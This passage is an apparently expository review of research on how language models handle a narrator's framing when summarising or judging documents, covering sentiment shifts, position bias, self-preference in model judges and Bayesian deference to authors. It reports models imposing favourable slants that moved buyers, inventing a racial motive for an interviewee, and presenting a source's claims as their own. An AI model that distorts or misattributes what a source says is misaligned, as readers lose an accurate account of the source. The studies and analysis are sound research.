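The first two rows cover summaries that neutralised the source's sentiment, and the other four cover summaries that imposed a new one. Averaged over the four models, about 13% of interview summaries were neutralised and 11% had a new sentiment imposed. For reviews, the figures were 15% and 5%. The 21.2% comes from one small model, Phi-3-mini, and the other three were between 6.2% and 7.4%. But all four turned positive reviews neutral more often than they made any other change. So the headline figure overstates how often models impose a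 slant, at least for these four. The draft doesn't break down the changes this way for Gemma and Qwen, which made more changes to interviews than any of the four.

*News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) also suggests that models tend to lose a writer's slant. It proposes a way to summarise news that keeps more of the journalist's morally charged words than existing methods do, which implies that ordinary summaries drop some of them.

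Some of the measured changes are probably labelling errors. Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customer's star rating in 92% of 500 sampled reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, the two labels would differ about 15% of the time (2 × 0.08 × 0.92) even if no summary changed the sentiment. The rate measured for the Llama models on reviews was no higher than that. The real rate of false differences is probably lower, because a review that is hard to classify tends to have a summary that is hard to classify in the same way, and because some customers give stars that don't match what they write. But the check covered only reviews, and the labels may be less reliable for interviews, which have several speakers and a more mixed tone.

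One reviewer objected that some changes of tone are reasonable editorial judgment, and that without human summaries to compare, nobody can tell whether models make more of these changes than people do. The researchers conceded that they had no human baseline, but replied that a summary of a product review, at least, should keep the customer's opinion. This is a fair answer for product reviews, whose purpose is to give an opinion, but it is less convincing for interviews, where the summariser has to decide which of several speakers' tones to reflect.

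### The effect on buyers

The published paper also reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary than after reading the original review. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people considered products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The reported 32% is therefore a difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 62%. People who read the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

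The researchers deliberately chose summaries that turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In the draft's data, only about 4% of review summaries from each of the four models did this. The experiment shows that readers respond strongly when a model imposes a favourable slant, but it doesn't show that a typical summary makes people buy more. The most common change in the draft's data, from positive to neutral, might well have the opposite effect, but the researchers did not test this.

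### Life stories

Personal narratives are a harder test, because a summary must also convey how people interpret their own experiences. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used 154 interviews in which Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. The relevant part of each interview averaged about 3,500 words. Three small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) summarised each one five times and listed the person's core values. Here the user is a researcher and the narrator is the interviewee, so there is no risk of confusing the two, unlike with "Me" in the Wikipedia arguments.

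The researchers compared the emotional wording of each summary with the interviewee's own words. Three psychology researchers who worked with the interviews also read eight of them in full and assessed the summaries. The models shifted towards an overly positive account, and the values they listed most often were resilience, family and personal growth. They also tended to omit painful events or rush past them. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted the death of the person's brother, and another mentioned a father's murder only in passing.

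In one case, a Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive encounters with white people. A model's summary interpreted this as "hatred for white people". The interviewee had described a lack of contact, and the model added a motive and a moral judgment. The model clearly imposed its own frame, and that frame made the narrator look worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models side with whoever tells the story.

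The positive tone is harder to interpret, because the prompt asked the models to focus on how the person finds meaning in life. Anyone asked to do that would probably write more about growth and family than about grief, so some of the frame may have come from the prompt.

A second part of the study avoids this problem. Subbiah and colleagues gave the models the same interviews and request again, but added a sentence stating the interviewee's race and gender. When the sentence identified the interviewee as a Black man, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or growth among his values. With Llama-3.1-8B, "hard work" appeared more often for white men and less often for white women. The interview and request were the same in both runs, so the change must come from what the models associate with the added label.

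This is the study's best evidence that models contribute something of their own, but it concerns associations with race and gender, which a model could have while still following the narrator's account of events. The researchers describe many of the differences they found as small and say that some of the models may still be good enough to use. They suspect that larger models would not solve the problem, but their comparison of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters is weak evidence for that. Privacy rules prevented them from sending the interviews to the large commercial models.

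### Frames that models supply on request

Models can also produce a slanted account with no narrator to copy. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025) gave GPT-4o short descriptions of 197 historical events from 2000 to 2025. For each event, the model spoke once as someone directly affected and once as someone indirectly affected, such as an official or a campaigner. It also described each event without a role.

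One event was the Illinois governor's 2003 decision to commute 167 death sentences. The model wrote that it felt as if "justice was erased" when given the role of a murder victim's relative, and called the decision a "historic act of moral courage" when given the role of a criminal justice advocate. The prompt contained only the event and the role, so the model supplied both interpretations.

The researchers measured how strongly each answer leaned towards language typical of its role. The average was 0.458 for people directly affected by the event and 0.384 for the others, so the model exaggerated more when it spoke as someone directly affected. They also used another model to estimate the probability that the two accounts of an event contradicted each other. This averaged 0.07, although it reached 0.83 for one event. Most pairs therefore differed in emphasis and tone but were compatible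 on the facts, as Owen's and Marta's accounts are.

The experiment shows that GPT-4o has ready-made frames for many roles, so a model could plausibly apply a familiar frame when it summarises a document. But the researchers asked for a point of view and provided no document whose frame the model could replace. The results fit the rival view equally well, because a model that can argue for or against the governor, depending on its role, may be just as likely to adopt the position of whichever narrator it reads.

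### Data that would separate the three outcomes

A fair test would have a model summarise Owen's account, Marta's account and a neutral list of the four agreed facts, several times each. Judges who don't know which source a summary came from would decide whom it favours. The score is the percentage of summaries that favour Owen minus the percentage that favour Marta. These are invented results for four models:

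| Model | Owen's account | Neutral account | Marta's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: inherits | +60 | 0 | −60 |
| B: neutralises | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| C: imposes a frame that favours managers | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| D: inherits and imposes | +20 | −20 | −60 |

If researchers tested only Marta's account, models A, C and D would look identical. Testing all three accounts gives two numbers for each model. The score on the neutral account measures the model's own lean, and half the framing shift between the two slanted accounts measures how far the narrator's slant moves the score. Model D leans 20 points towards Marta, and the narrator moves its score by 40 points in either direction. If a neutral account is hard to write, the average of the scores on the two slanted accounts can replace the neutral score, provided Owen and Marta slant their accounts equally and the model responds equally to both.

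Model D is also evidence that both views can be right about the same model. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the models made the narrator's reading more definite in 20 of 72 responses and replaced it with their own in 9.

The score would miss a frame that favours neither person. A model might summarise both accounts as "a breakdown in communication over changing requirements", which neither Owen nor Marta had suggested. Judges would mark that summary as favouring neither, so it would count as neutralising even though the model had imposed its own interpretation. The stories of resilience and growth in the life-story study are frames of this kind. To detect them, judges would also have to record what each summary presents as the problem and its cause.

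When a narrator's frame survives in a summary, the model may have adopted the narrator's viewpoint or may have reported it faithfully. A sentiment classifier would probably give the same label to a summary that states Owen's reading as fact and one that attributes it to him, so judges would have to record attribution separately. None of the summary studies above reports attribution, so even a complete table comparing source and summary sentiment would not show how often models had adopted a narrator's viewpoint.

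Researchers could start with the BBC summaries, since the original articles are available. They would need to record which frame each article and each summary uses. Labeling them only as framed or not framed would be of little use, because a full-length article almost always contains some evaluative language or emphasis. Nearly every article would count as framed, so almost every framed summary would seem to have inherited its frame from the article.

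## The view that position and familiar wording explain the shifts

On this view, a model's conclusion changes with where a passage appears in the input, how the question is worded, and perhaps how closely the text resembles the model's own writing, regardless of who the narrator is. The model might favour Owen over Marta simply because his complaint comes before her reply in the personnel file.

On this view, narrators can still influence the model through the order and wording of their accounts. A model that gives extra weight to opening paragraphs, for example, will favour whoever wrote them. But the sceptic denies that the model responds to who is speaking. If position causes a shift, swapping the two accounts should reverse it, and averaging over both orders should remove it. If the model instead sides with complainants, swapping the accounts will make no difference, so averaging won't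 remove the shift.

### The neglected middle of long documents

*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) measured position bias in summaries of research papers, news stories and other long texts, written by models including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. A checking program compared each summary sentence with every part of the source and recorded whether the best-matching part supported it. In four of the six collections of texts, summaries were generally less faithful to the middle of the source than to its beginning and end, and sentences about the middle more often contained claims that the source did not support.

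A bias like this would help authors. A scientific paper usually gives the author's interpretation in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, with the methods and detailed results in between. A model that handles the middle badly would tend to repeat the interpretation and garble the data that might contradict it, even if it had no tendency to trust the author. The same bias could favor Owen's complaint if it opened with an accusation, closed with a demand, and had the emails about the data list in between.

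But beginnings and ends also differ from middles in what they contain. Introductions and conclusions make general claims, which are probably easier to summarise accurately than a page of results. To separate position from content, Wan and colleagues reordered the sources so that the most important parts came at the start, in the middle or at the end. These are the faithfulness scores for GPT-4o's summaries, out of 100:

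| Source | Important parts at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers (ArXiv) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Groups of news stories | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Groups of short scientific texts | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Sets of 100 documents | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Position made a large difference in the sets of 100 documents, where GPT-4o did much better when the important material came last. It made almost no difference in research papers, where the middle was, if anything, the best place. So the argument that position bias favours authors is weakest for research papers, even though it seems to fit them best. However, the scores measure accuracy, and a summary can be accurate about every section and still adopt the author's interpretation. A more direct test would move the interpretation to the middle of a paper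 and the data to both ends, then check which the model's conclusion followed.

### Two documents that contradict each other

Order matters more when documents disagree. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether exercise can lower cholesterol. Each question came with two web pages, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. The models had 4 to 14 billion parameters. Two of them reason at length before answering by default, and the researchers turned off this "thinking" mode.

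| Pages the models read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% |

Every model was more accurate when the correct page came first. Reversing the pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model, and 18.6% on average. Accuracy differed by an average of 11.1 points between the two orders, so moving the incorrect page to the front must have changed about 15 answers in 100 from right to wrong and about 4 in 100 from wrong to right. The models therefore tended to follow whichever page came first.

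The researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model, so random sampling did not cause these flips. Some flips were large. On the cholesterol question, Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of almost 100% with one order and almost 0% with the other. One of the six models, Qwen3.5-9B, had no statistically clear preference for the first page, but 11.4% of its answers still changed.

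An organisation that files each complaint ahead of the reply could easily mistake this effect for a bias towards complainants. But order is far from the only influence, even in these models. Reversing two pages changed accuracy by 11 points, while replacing the correct page with the incorrect one changed it by 49.

A study of a larger model found a smaller effect. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 controversial questions and more than 15,000 web passages arguing for one answer or the other. Given one passage on each side, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the passage supporting that answer came first.

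Naphade also found that repetition can persuade models. When every passage opposed the model's original answer, the four models tested changed their answers in 63% to 68% of cases after reading different sources, and in 70% to 77% after reading several paraphrases of a single source. A narrator may therefore be more persuasive when they repeat a claim in the title, the opening and the conclusion. The effect weakened when the model had first read one passage on each side, which is closer to judging a dispute.

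In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues measured how consistently 15 models judged the same material in different orders. They also measured consistency across repeated runs to account for ordinary instability.

### Position bias in newer models

Position bias seems to be shrinking. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions whose answer appeared in one of 20 documents, and moved that document to five positions. Earlier work had found that GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 points of accuracy when the document was in the middle. In the new tests, the gap between the best and worst positions in English was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Most models had larger gaps in other languages.

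The researchers also tested two DeepSeek models in thinking mode and found that their accuracy was nearly the same wherever the document was placed. They then examined 65 questions on which thinking had improved DeepSeek-V3.2's results. In 38.4% of the cases they classified, the version without thinking had not compared conflicting information in the documents.

This is a serious problem for the sceptic's explanation, since many of the strongest models now reason before they answer. If such a model still drew different conclusions from Owen's account than from Marta's, position would be an unlikely cause. However, finding the one document that contains an answer is easier than weighing two opposed accounts. Han and colleagues' test would be more relevant, but they ran it only on small models that did not reason before answering. Naphade found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost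 no difference, but the request came after the model's first answer, so the reasoning may only have justified that answer.

### Whether models prefer their own writing

Self-preference could produce a shift if one version of a document resembled the judging model's own prose. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text. Other researchers suggested that models simply prefer wording they find predictable.

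Later work cast doubt on the size of the self-preference effect. A model that writes good answers should score them highly, so a high score for its own work is not necessarily bias. Judges are also less reliable on hard questions, and one 2026 analysis attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to this uncertainty.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. In each of 30 runs, every model chose 20 for a story. The models could not leave their own style on the sentences, but a simple program still identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

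The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made each one. Seven of them gave their own selections higher scores on average. But nearly every judge also gave high scores to the selections made by Kimi K2.6, the model with the largest apparent self-preference. The average advantage that models gave their own selections was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score.

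In a second experiment, the researchers labeled each selection with a source. They paired each judge's own selections with others it had scored about equally, then presented each selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The label alone moved the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, while the actual source had no measurable effect.

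All ten models gave work higher scores when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Six raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the other. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the two judges that barely distinguished between selections, lowered scores under both labels, but by more when the work was attributed to "another language model".

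The researchers repeated the label test on 90 research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The effect therefore isn't always favourable, and it appears to be small in ordinary prose.

These results are hard for the sceptic to explain. The selection, its wording and its place in the prompt stayed the same, yet the score depended on who the judge believed had made the selection. This shows that information about authorship can change a judgment on its own, though not that models side with narrators, since the author was the model itself. The experiments provide less evidence about familiar wording, because they removed or evened out differences in style that might affect a model's preference.

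### When a model writes the reworded versions

In many matched-pair studies, a model writes at least one version. If the judge comes from the same family as the writer, any preference for familiar prose could look like an effect of framing. This objection applies to Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, which compared people's own Reddit posts with a model's retellings, and to tests in which a model rewrites manuscripts for an AI reviewer.

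Suppose the judge finds an account more convincing when a related model has written it. In these invented results, rewriting moves the verdict 6 points in favour of whoever is telling the story:

| How often the model blames Marta | Owen's account | Marta's account | Framing shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the person's own words | 54% | 50% | 4 points |
| Rewritten by a related model | 60% | 44% | 16 points |

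A study that compared Owen's own words with the rewritten version of Marta's account would find a shift of 10 points (54 − 44), 6 of which would come from the rewriting. Rewriting both accounts would increase the error, because it would make each one more convincing and raise the shift to 16 points, when the shift between the original accounts is only 4.

A better control is to have the model rewrite Owen's account without changing his point of view. Any difference between that version and the original comes from the rewriting. Researchers can also use writers and judges from different developers, or have people write both versions. Farzi and colleagues avoided the problem by changing only a username.

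It isn't clear how large this confound is in practice. In Naphade's study, an OpenAI model wrote the paraphrases, and people had presumably written most of the web passages. With only one or two passages, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer more often after reading the web passages. The paraphrases had the larger effect only as their number grew, which suggests that repetition mattered more than any general persuasiveness of machine-written prose. But Llama and the OpenAI model are not closely related, so the result does not rule out that models prefer text in their own style.

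### The wording of the question

Models also give contradictory answers when asked the same question in positive and negative form. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge whether answers were truthful, texts were toxic, sentences were grammatical, and responses gave practical help with a forbidden goal. They asked each question both ways, for example whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A model contradicted itself if it gave the same answer to both.

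The contradiction rate ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66% for Llama 3.2 1B, which is worse than the 50% that random answers would produce. The Llama models tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, while the OpenAI models tended to reject it. The lowest rates may be mostly noise, since Ayyagari found that verdicts can change about as often between identical runs.

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if readers could reasonably interpret two wordings differently, a model's different answers are not evidence of failure. "Toxic" and "non-toxic" are fairly clean opposites, but "Was Marta unfair?" and "Was Marta fair?" are less so, because someone could think her decision was neither fair nor unfair.

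Naming a possible answer in the question can have a larger effect. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked about each of 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and robotics in many different ways. In one legal case, someone wanted to sue a national chain whose local shop had closed. The researchers could ask which legal category the case belonged to, or "Is this a courts question?"

The nine open models answered 55% to 62% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when the question was neutral. Their accuracy was 67% to 90% when the question named the right answer and 28% to 61% when it named a wrong one. The gap between these two conditions was 60 points for Mistral 7B but only 6 for Llama-3.1-70B.

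The study's most striking result, that no model answered every yes-or-no version of any case correctly, is less informative. Each case had about 63 versions, so a model that was right 95% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get all 63 right in only about 4% of cases. The models tested were right 52% to 61% of the time, not far above guessing. Kim and colleagues also asked for immediate answers, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

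Question wording can't easily explain a framing shift, because in a matched pair the researcher asks the same question about both versions. But it can hide a shift if the question makes a model answer "yes" nearly every time, which leaves the narrator little room to change the answer. The document can also contain its own leading question. A post might end "Was I wrong to complain after she moved the deadline?", and a retelling from the other side will contain a different question. Asking the model both whether Marta acted fairly and whether she acted unfairly would help separate the effect of the question from that of the account.

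### Text that has nothing to do with the question

Even irrelevant text can change the opinions a model expresses. In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) asked models to respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic and a social scale. They inserted the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each statement. They repeated the test with 40 combinations of instructions to make sure the effect did not depend on a particular prompt.

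The main results come from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers chose because its makers had removed its tendency to refuse questions. A paragraph about tables moved its economic score 1.19 points to the right, and paragraphs about bottles, cups and plates moved it about 1 point in the same direction. In some responses, the model compared the economy to the object or spoke as if it were the object.

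The extra text alone doesn't explain these shifts, since paragraphs about jazz, reggae and hip-hop had almost no effect on the economic score. Relevant text had a much larger effect, with the paragraph about Donald Trump moving the economic score by 5.25 points and the social score by 3.01. The text about household objects generally had little effect on Mistral-7B, the other model tested.

A small shift within a matched pair therefore needs a control. For example, Owen might mention that he was at his sister's wedding the weekend before he delivered the report. If leaving out the wedding moves the verdict as much as changing the narrator does, the narrator's point of view may not be the cause. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's small edits served as such a control and changed far fewer verdicts than the retellings did.

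### Which matched-pair results resist the explanation

The best evidence against this view comes from experiments that keep the facts and their order the same and change very little of the wording. Several of the results so far come from such experiments, but others do not.

| Result | What changes between versions | Could position explain it? | Could familiar or incidental wording explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
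| Farzi and colleagues: less blame for "Me" | A username | No | Possibly, if models avoid "Me" as an answer |
| Wang and colleagues: "I believe" persuades more than "they believe" | Who holds the opinion | No | Unlikely |
| Chae and colleagues: higher scores for "your own" work | A label | No | Unlikely |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva: retellings change 24.3% of verdicts | The whole text | Possibly | Yes, in part |
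| Cheng and colleagues: models clear both narrators | The whole text and the user's side | Possibly | Yes, in part |
| Han and colleagues: the first page has more influence | The order of two pages | Yes | No |

Most of the sceptic's explanations do not fit the "Me" result well, but the models may simply give "Me" a low probability as an answer to a question about who behaved badly. Asking who behaved *better* would test this, because models that favour the narrator would then choose "Me" more often, while models that avoid the word would still choose it less often.

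The "Me" effect was also strongest in small models, which are the most sensitive to order and question wording. Isley and colleagues found no overall lean in newer models.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) controls content more tightly than full retellings do. Every version of a scenario has the same decision, benefit and downside, and only the wording of the probability changes, from the chance of a gain to the chance of a loss. This isolates equivalence framing but leaves out the emphasis and interpretation that a narrator adds.

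The *FRAGILE* benchmark, described in *Framing Matters* (2026), tests something closer to narrator framing. It covers moral dilemmas, medical triage, legal judgments and conflicts between personal obligations. Each scenario keeps the same facts and the same two possible decisions while the presentation changes, for example through narration that reflects particular values or more vivid storytelling. On average, 28.6% of decisions flipped, consistently in the direction the framing was meant to favour.

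The shifts run in a consistent direction, so random instability or incidental changes of wording are unlikely to have caused them. Position is also a poor explanation, unless the versions that favour one decision tend to put the facts supporting it in the same place. The researchers also found that the model's internal state when it decided reflected concepts that matched the frame.

The sceptic can still reply that vivid or value-laden language moved the models and would have done so whoever was speaking. That is probably true of many of the flips. But choosing such language is part of narrating, so a sceptic who argues this accepts that framing works and disputes only whether the model takes the narrator's side. Researchers could settle that point by attributing the same vivid account to Owen in one version and to an uninvolved colleague in another, with every other word unchanged.

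## The view that deferring to the author is often correct

On this view, a model that moves towards the narrator's conclusion may be responding correctly to evidence, because the narrator usually knows more than the document shows. Owen was there when Marta took over his calls, heard how she put it, and may know how she treats other people who miss deadlines. A personnel officer who reads his complaint has only the four facts and Owen's interpretation of them, and it would be odd to give that interpretation no weight. The same is true of a doctor's referral letter or an engineer's report on a cracked beam.

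This view requires only that authors' framing carries some information, not that authors are always right. If the framing is informative, a framing shift above zero is not automatically an error.

### Testimony and the choice of words

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything people tell us. Gelfert (2018) writes in *Testimony* that most of them consider it an important source of knowledge but disagree about when a listener may rely on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main positions. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while non-reductionists hold that a listener may believe a speaker by default, unless something indicates that the statement is false or unlikely to be true. On either theory, the personnel officer should be more careful with Owen, who has a stake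 in the outcome, than with a doctor who has nothing to gain.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an expert's word should replace the listener's own reasons or be added to them as a strong reason. A model that followed the first view could accept a paper's conclusion without checking it against the results. The second view suits a reviewer better, because a reviewer's job is to do that checking.

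An author's opinion can be evidence even when the reader doesn't know what it is based on. In *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, Roche describes a head of department who emails everyone that a meeting is at 4:30 tomorrow. You then learn that John, a trusted colleague, believes it is at 3:30 today. You don't know why he thinks so, but he probably has a reason, such as a later change of plan, so you should become less sure that the email is right.

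This kind of inference can fail, as Roche shows with a card drawn from a full pack. Suppose John has seen the card. Learning that it is black makes it more likely that he saw the ace of spades, and so has proof that the card is an ace. But it doesn't make an ace any more likely, because the chance is 1 in 13 for both black cards and the whole pack. Roche proves that a hint that someone has good evidence does support the conclusion if the hint never counts against the conclusion once we know whether that evidence exists. The card example fails this condition because, if the card is not the ace of spades, being black makes it less likely to be an ace.

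A listener can learn something even from a speaker's choice between two equivalent wordings. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, had people roll a six-sided die six times and describe the outcome. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of people described the result in terms of black if black was the rare colour, but only 36% did if it was the common one. People tend to mention whatever is more frequent than they expected. A patient who hears about a treatment's "mortality rate" instead of its "survival rate" therefore has some reason to suspect that more patients die than usual.

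Sher and McKenzie found a similar pattern with Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Participants read a full description of both programmes, chose one, and then described them for a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The wording was some evidence of the speaker's preference, although the researchers treat this result as preliminary.

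Sher and McKenzie call two descriptions information equivalent if a listener can draw the same relevant conclusions from a speaker's use of either one. Two descriptions can thus be logically equivalent without being information equivalent. This complicates the matched-pair experiments. The researcher assigns the wording, so it carries no information about the case, but the model has no way to detect that. A small framing shift might be a sensible response to ordinary documents, applied to an artificial one.

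### Reporting, assessing and deciding

How much the narrator's framing should count depends on what the user wants. If the personnel officer asks what Owen's complaint says, the answer has to include his view that Marta punished him. A summary that gave only the four agreed facts would be unfaithful because it would leave out the reason he wrote the complaint.

If the officer asks whether Marta punished Owen, the model should treat Owen's view as one piece of evidence and weigh it against the emails, Marta's reply and his interest in the outcome. If the officer asks instead whether to give Owen his calls back, the model should also consider the consequences. Returning them might be sensible even if Owen is probably wrong about Marta's motives, as long as it causes little trouble and the client doesn't mind.

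Deleting a few words can turn a report into an assessment. "The authors say that the drug is promising" is accurate as long as the authors said it, even if the drug is useless. If a model shortens this to "The drug is promising", the claim becomes the model's own and is accurate only if the drug is promising. This is viewpoint adoption, and it can happen even if the model has examined none of the evidence.

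*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of how models answer questions about documents for journalists, found errors of this kind and called them "attribution drift". For example, a model asserted as its own view concerns that a news article had quoted from a source. A journalist who reads such an answer can't judge whether the original speaker is trustworthy, because the answer doesn't identify the speaker. The researchers' list of error types had no category for this, so they often recorded it as "miscellaneous". Other studies with similar lists may therefore miss it.

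Context sometimes makes it clear whose view a sentence reports, even without a phrase like "Owen says". Under the heading "Summary of Owen's complaint", most readers will take every sentence as Owen's view. The missing attribution becomes a problem when someone copies one of those sentences into another report, or when the officer asked for an assessment and received Owen's opinion as if it were the model's.

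### Neutral and framing-preserving summaries

*Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025), a competition entry on news articles, shows how two very different summaries can both be legitimate. The task was to identify how an article presents a named person or organisation, using three broad roles (protagonist, antagonist and innocent) and 22 detailed ones, such as "peacemaker" and "deceiver". In one article, Bill Gates "claimed" that his carbon footprint was not an issue during a "carefully constructed interview". The correct label is antagonist, whether or not he deserves it.

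The researchers tried giving GPT-4o a summary in place of the full article. One prompt asked for a summary focused on the person or organisation in a "factual and neutral tone". The other told the model to "mirror the language and implicit bias of the article itself" and to write as though it were the original author. These are the results on the development set with the basic prompt:

| What GPT-4o read | Broad role correct | Broad and detailed roles both correct |
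|---|---|---|
| Full article | 93% | 29% |
| Neutral summary | 69% | 22% |
| Framing-preserving summary | 95% | 33% |

The neutral summary did worst because it removed much of the framing that the task was about. Someone studying media bias should prefer the framing-preserving summary, which did about as well as the full article, but the neutral one is the better choice for a reader who wants to know what Gates did. The experiment can't show which summary describes him more accurately, because its correct answers describe the article's framing and not the facts.

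The neutral summaries still led to the right broad role in 69% of cases. One likely reason is that neutral wording keeps the author's selection of facts, and a list of someone's failures makes them look bad in any tone. But the neutral prompt also included an instruction to state the person's "framing within the event", so some summaries may have mentioned the framing directly.

Neither prompt asked for attribution. The neutral one told the model not to refer to "the article", and the other told it to write in the author's voice. A sentence such as "The article presents Gates as a hypocrite" would have preserved the framing without adopting it. The summary that preserved the framing is good input for a program that classifies framing, but it would mislead a reader who mistook it for the model's own assessment.

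### How far favourable wording should move a conclusion

Probability theory gives a rule for how much weight an author's framing deserves when the task is to assess a claim. It is easiest to state in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe the reader's belief before seeing the framing, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the author would write this way if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would if it were false.

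Suppose a reader thinks a new treatment is as likely to work as not, then reads a favourable description of a trial. In this invented example, authors write favourably 90% of the time when a treatment works and 60% of the time when it doesn't. The 60% allows for spin, which is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than its data support. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds that the treatment works rise from 1 to 1.5, a probability of 60%.

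A favourable description should therefore raise the reader's probability that the treatment works, but only by 10 points, from 50% to 60%. An unfavourable description would be much stronger evidence, because authors write one in 10% of cases when the treatment works and in 40% when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.25, and the probability falls from 50% to 20%. If authors described every treatment favourably, the ratio would be 1 and a favourable description would not change the probability.

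Whether to use the treatment depends on the probability that it works and on how the benefit compares with the harm. At 60%, using it would make sense if the benefit when it works is as large as the harm when it fails. If the harm is three times the benefit, the probability would have to be above 75%.

Owen's framing should probably count for less than a researcher's, because people who have lost part of their job tend to feel wronged whether or not their manager acted fairly. If Owen would write an accusing complaint in 95% of cases when Marta was unfair and in 85% when she was fair, the likelihood ratio is about 1.12, and his tone should raise a 50% probability that she was unfair to about 53%. Deference is easiest to defend when the author is well informed and has no stake in the conclusion, and many of the documents people give to models don't have such an author.

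### When the evidence screens off the framing

The framing stops being useful once the reader can see everything it was based on. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%. The sprinkler then "screens off" the night, meaning that also learning it is night does not change the chance.

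Yudkowsky argues that a full argument does the same to the reputation of the person who makes it:

P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

In the treatment example, suppose trials give good results 80% of the time when a treatment works and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Authors write favourably about all of the good results and half of the poor ones. As before, they write favourably 90% of the time when the treatment works (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 60% of the time when it doesn't (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). But their framing now depends only on the results, so a reader who can see the results learns nothing more from it.

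| What the reader sees | Probability that the treatment works |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Favourable wording, no results | 60% |
| Good results, favourable wording | 80% |
| Poor results, favourable wording | 20% |
| Poor results, unfavourable wording | 20% |

When the reader can see the poor results, the likelihood ratio of the wording is 1, so the correct answer is 20% for both versions. A model that answered 20% for the unfavourable version and 35% for the favourable one would be mistaken, although a reader who couldn't see the results would be right to take the wording into account.

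Evidence rarely screens off an author's authority completely. Yudkowsky notes that a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that a reader hasn't seen, and that judging a step in an argument can take decades of experience. In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson added that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Evidence also doesn't screen off authority for a reader who can't follow it, such as a model given a page of statistics it can't interpret.

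Suppose the researchers who ran the trial with poor results know that a faulty pump gave many patients too low a dose, but the paper doesn't mention it. Given the same results, they might then be 1.5 times as likely to write optimistically if the treatment works as if it doesn't. Their optimism would then raise the probability that the treatment works from 20% to about 27%.

A model that defers sensibly will therefore show a larger framing shift when it has only an author's summary than when it also has the full results. Researchers could test this, and if the shift stays the same size, the model is following the wording for some other reason.

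### The same text with a different author

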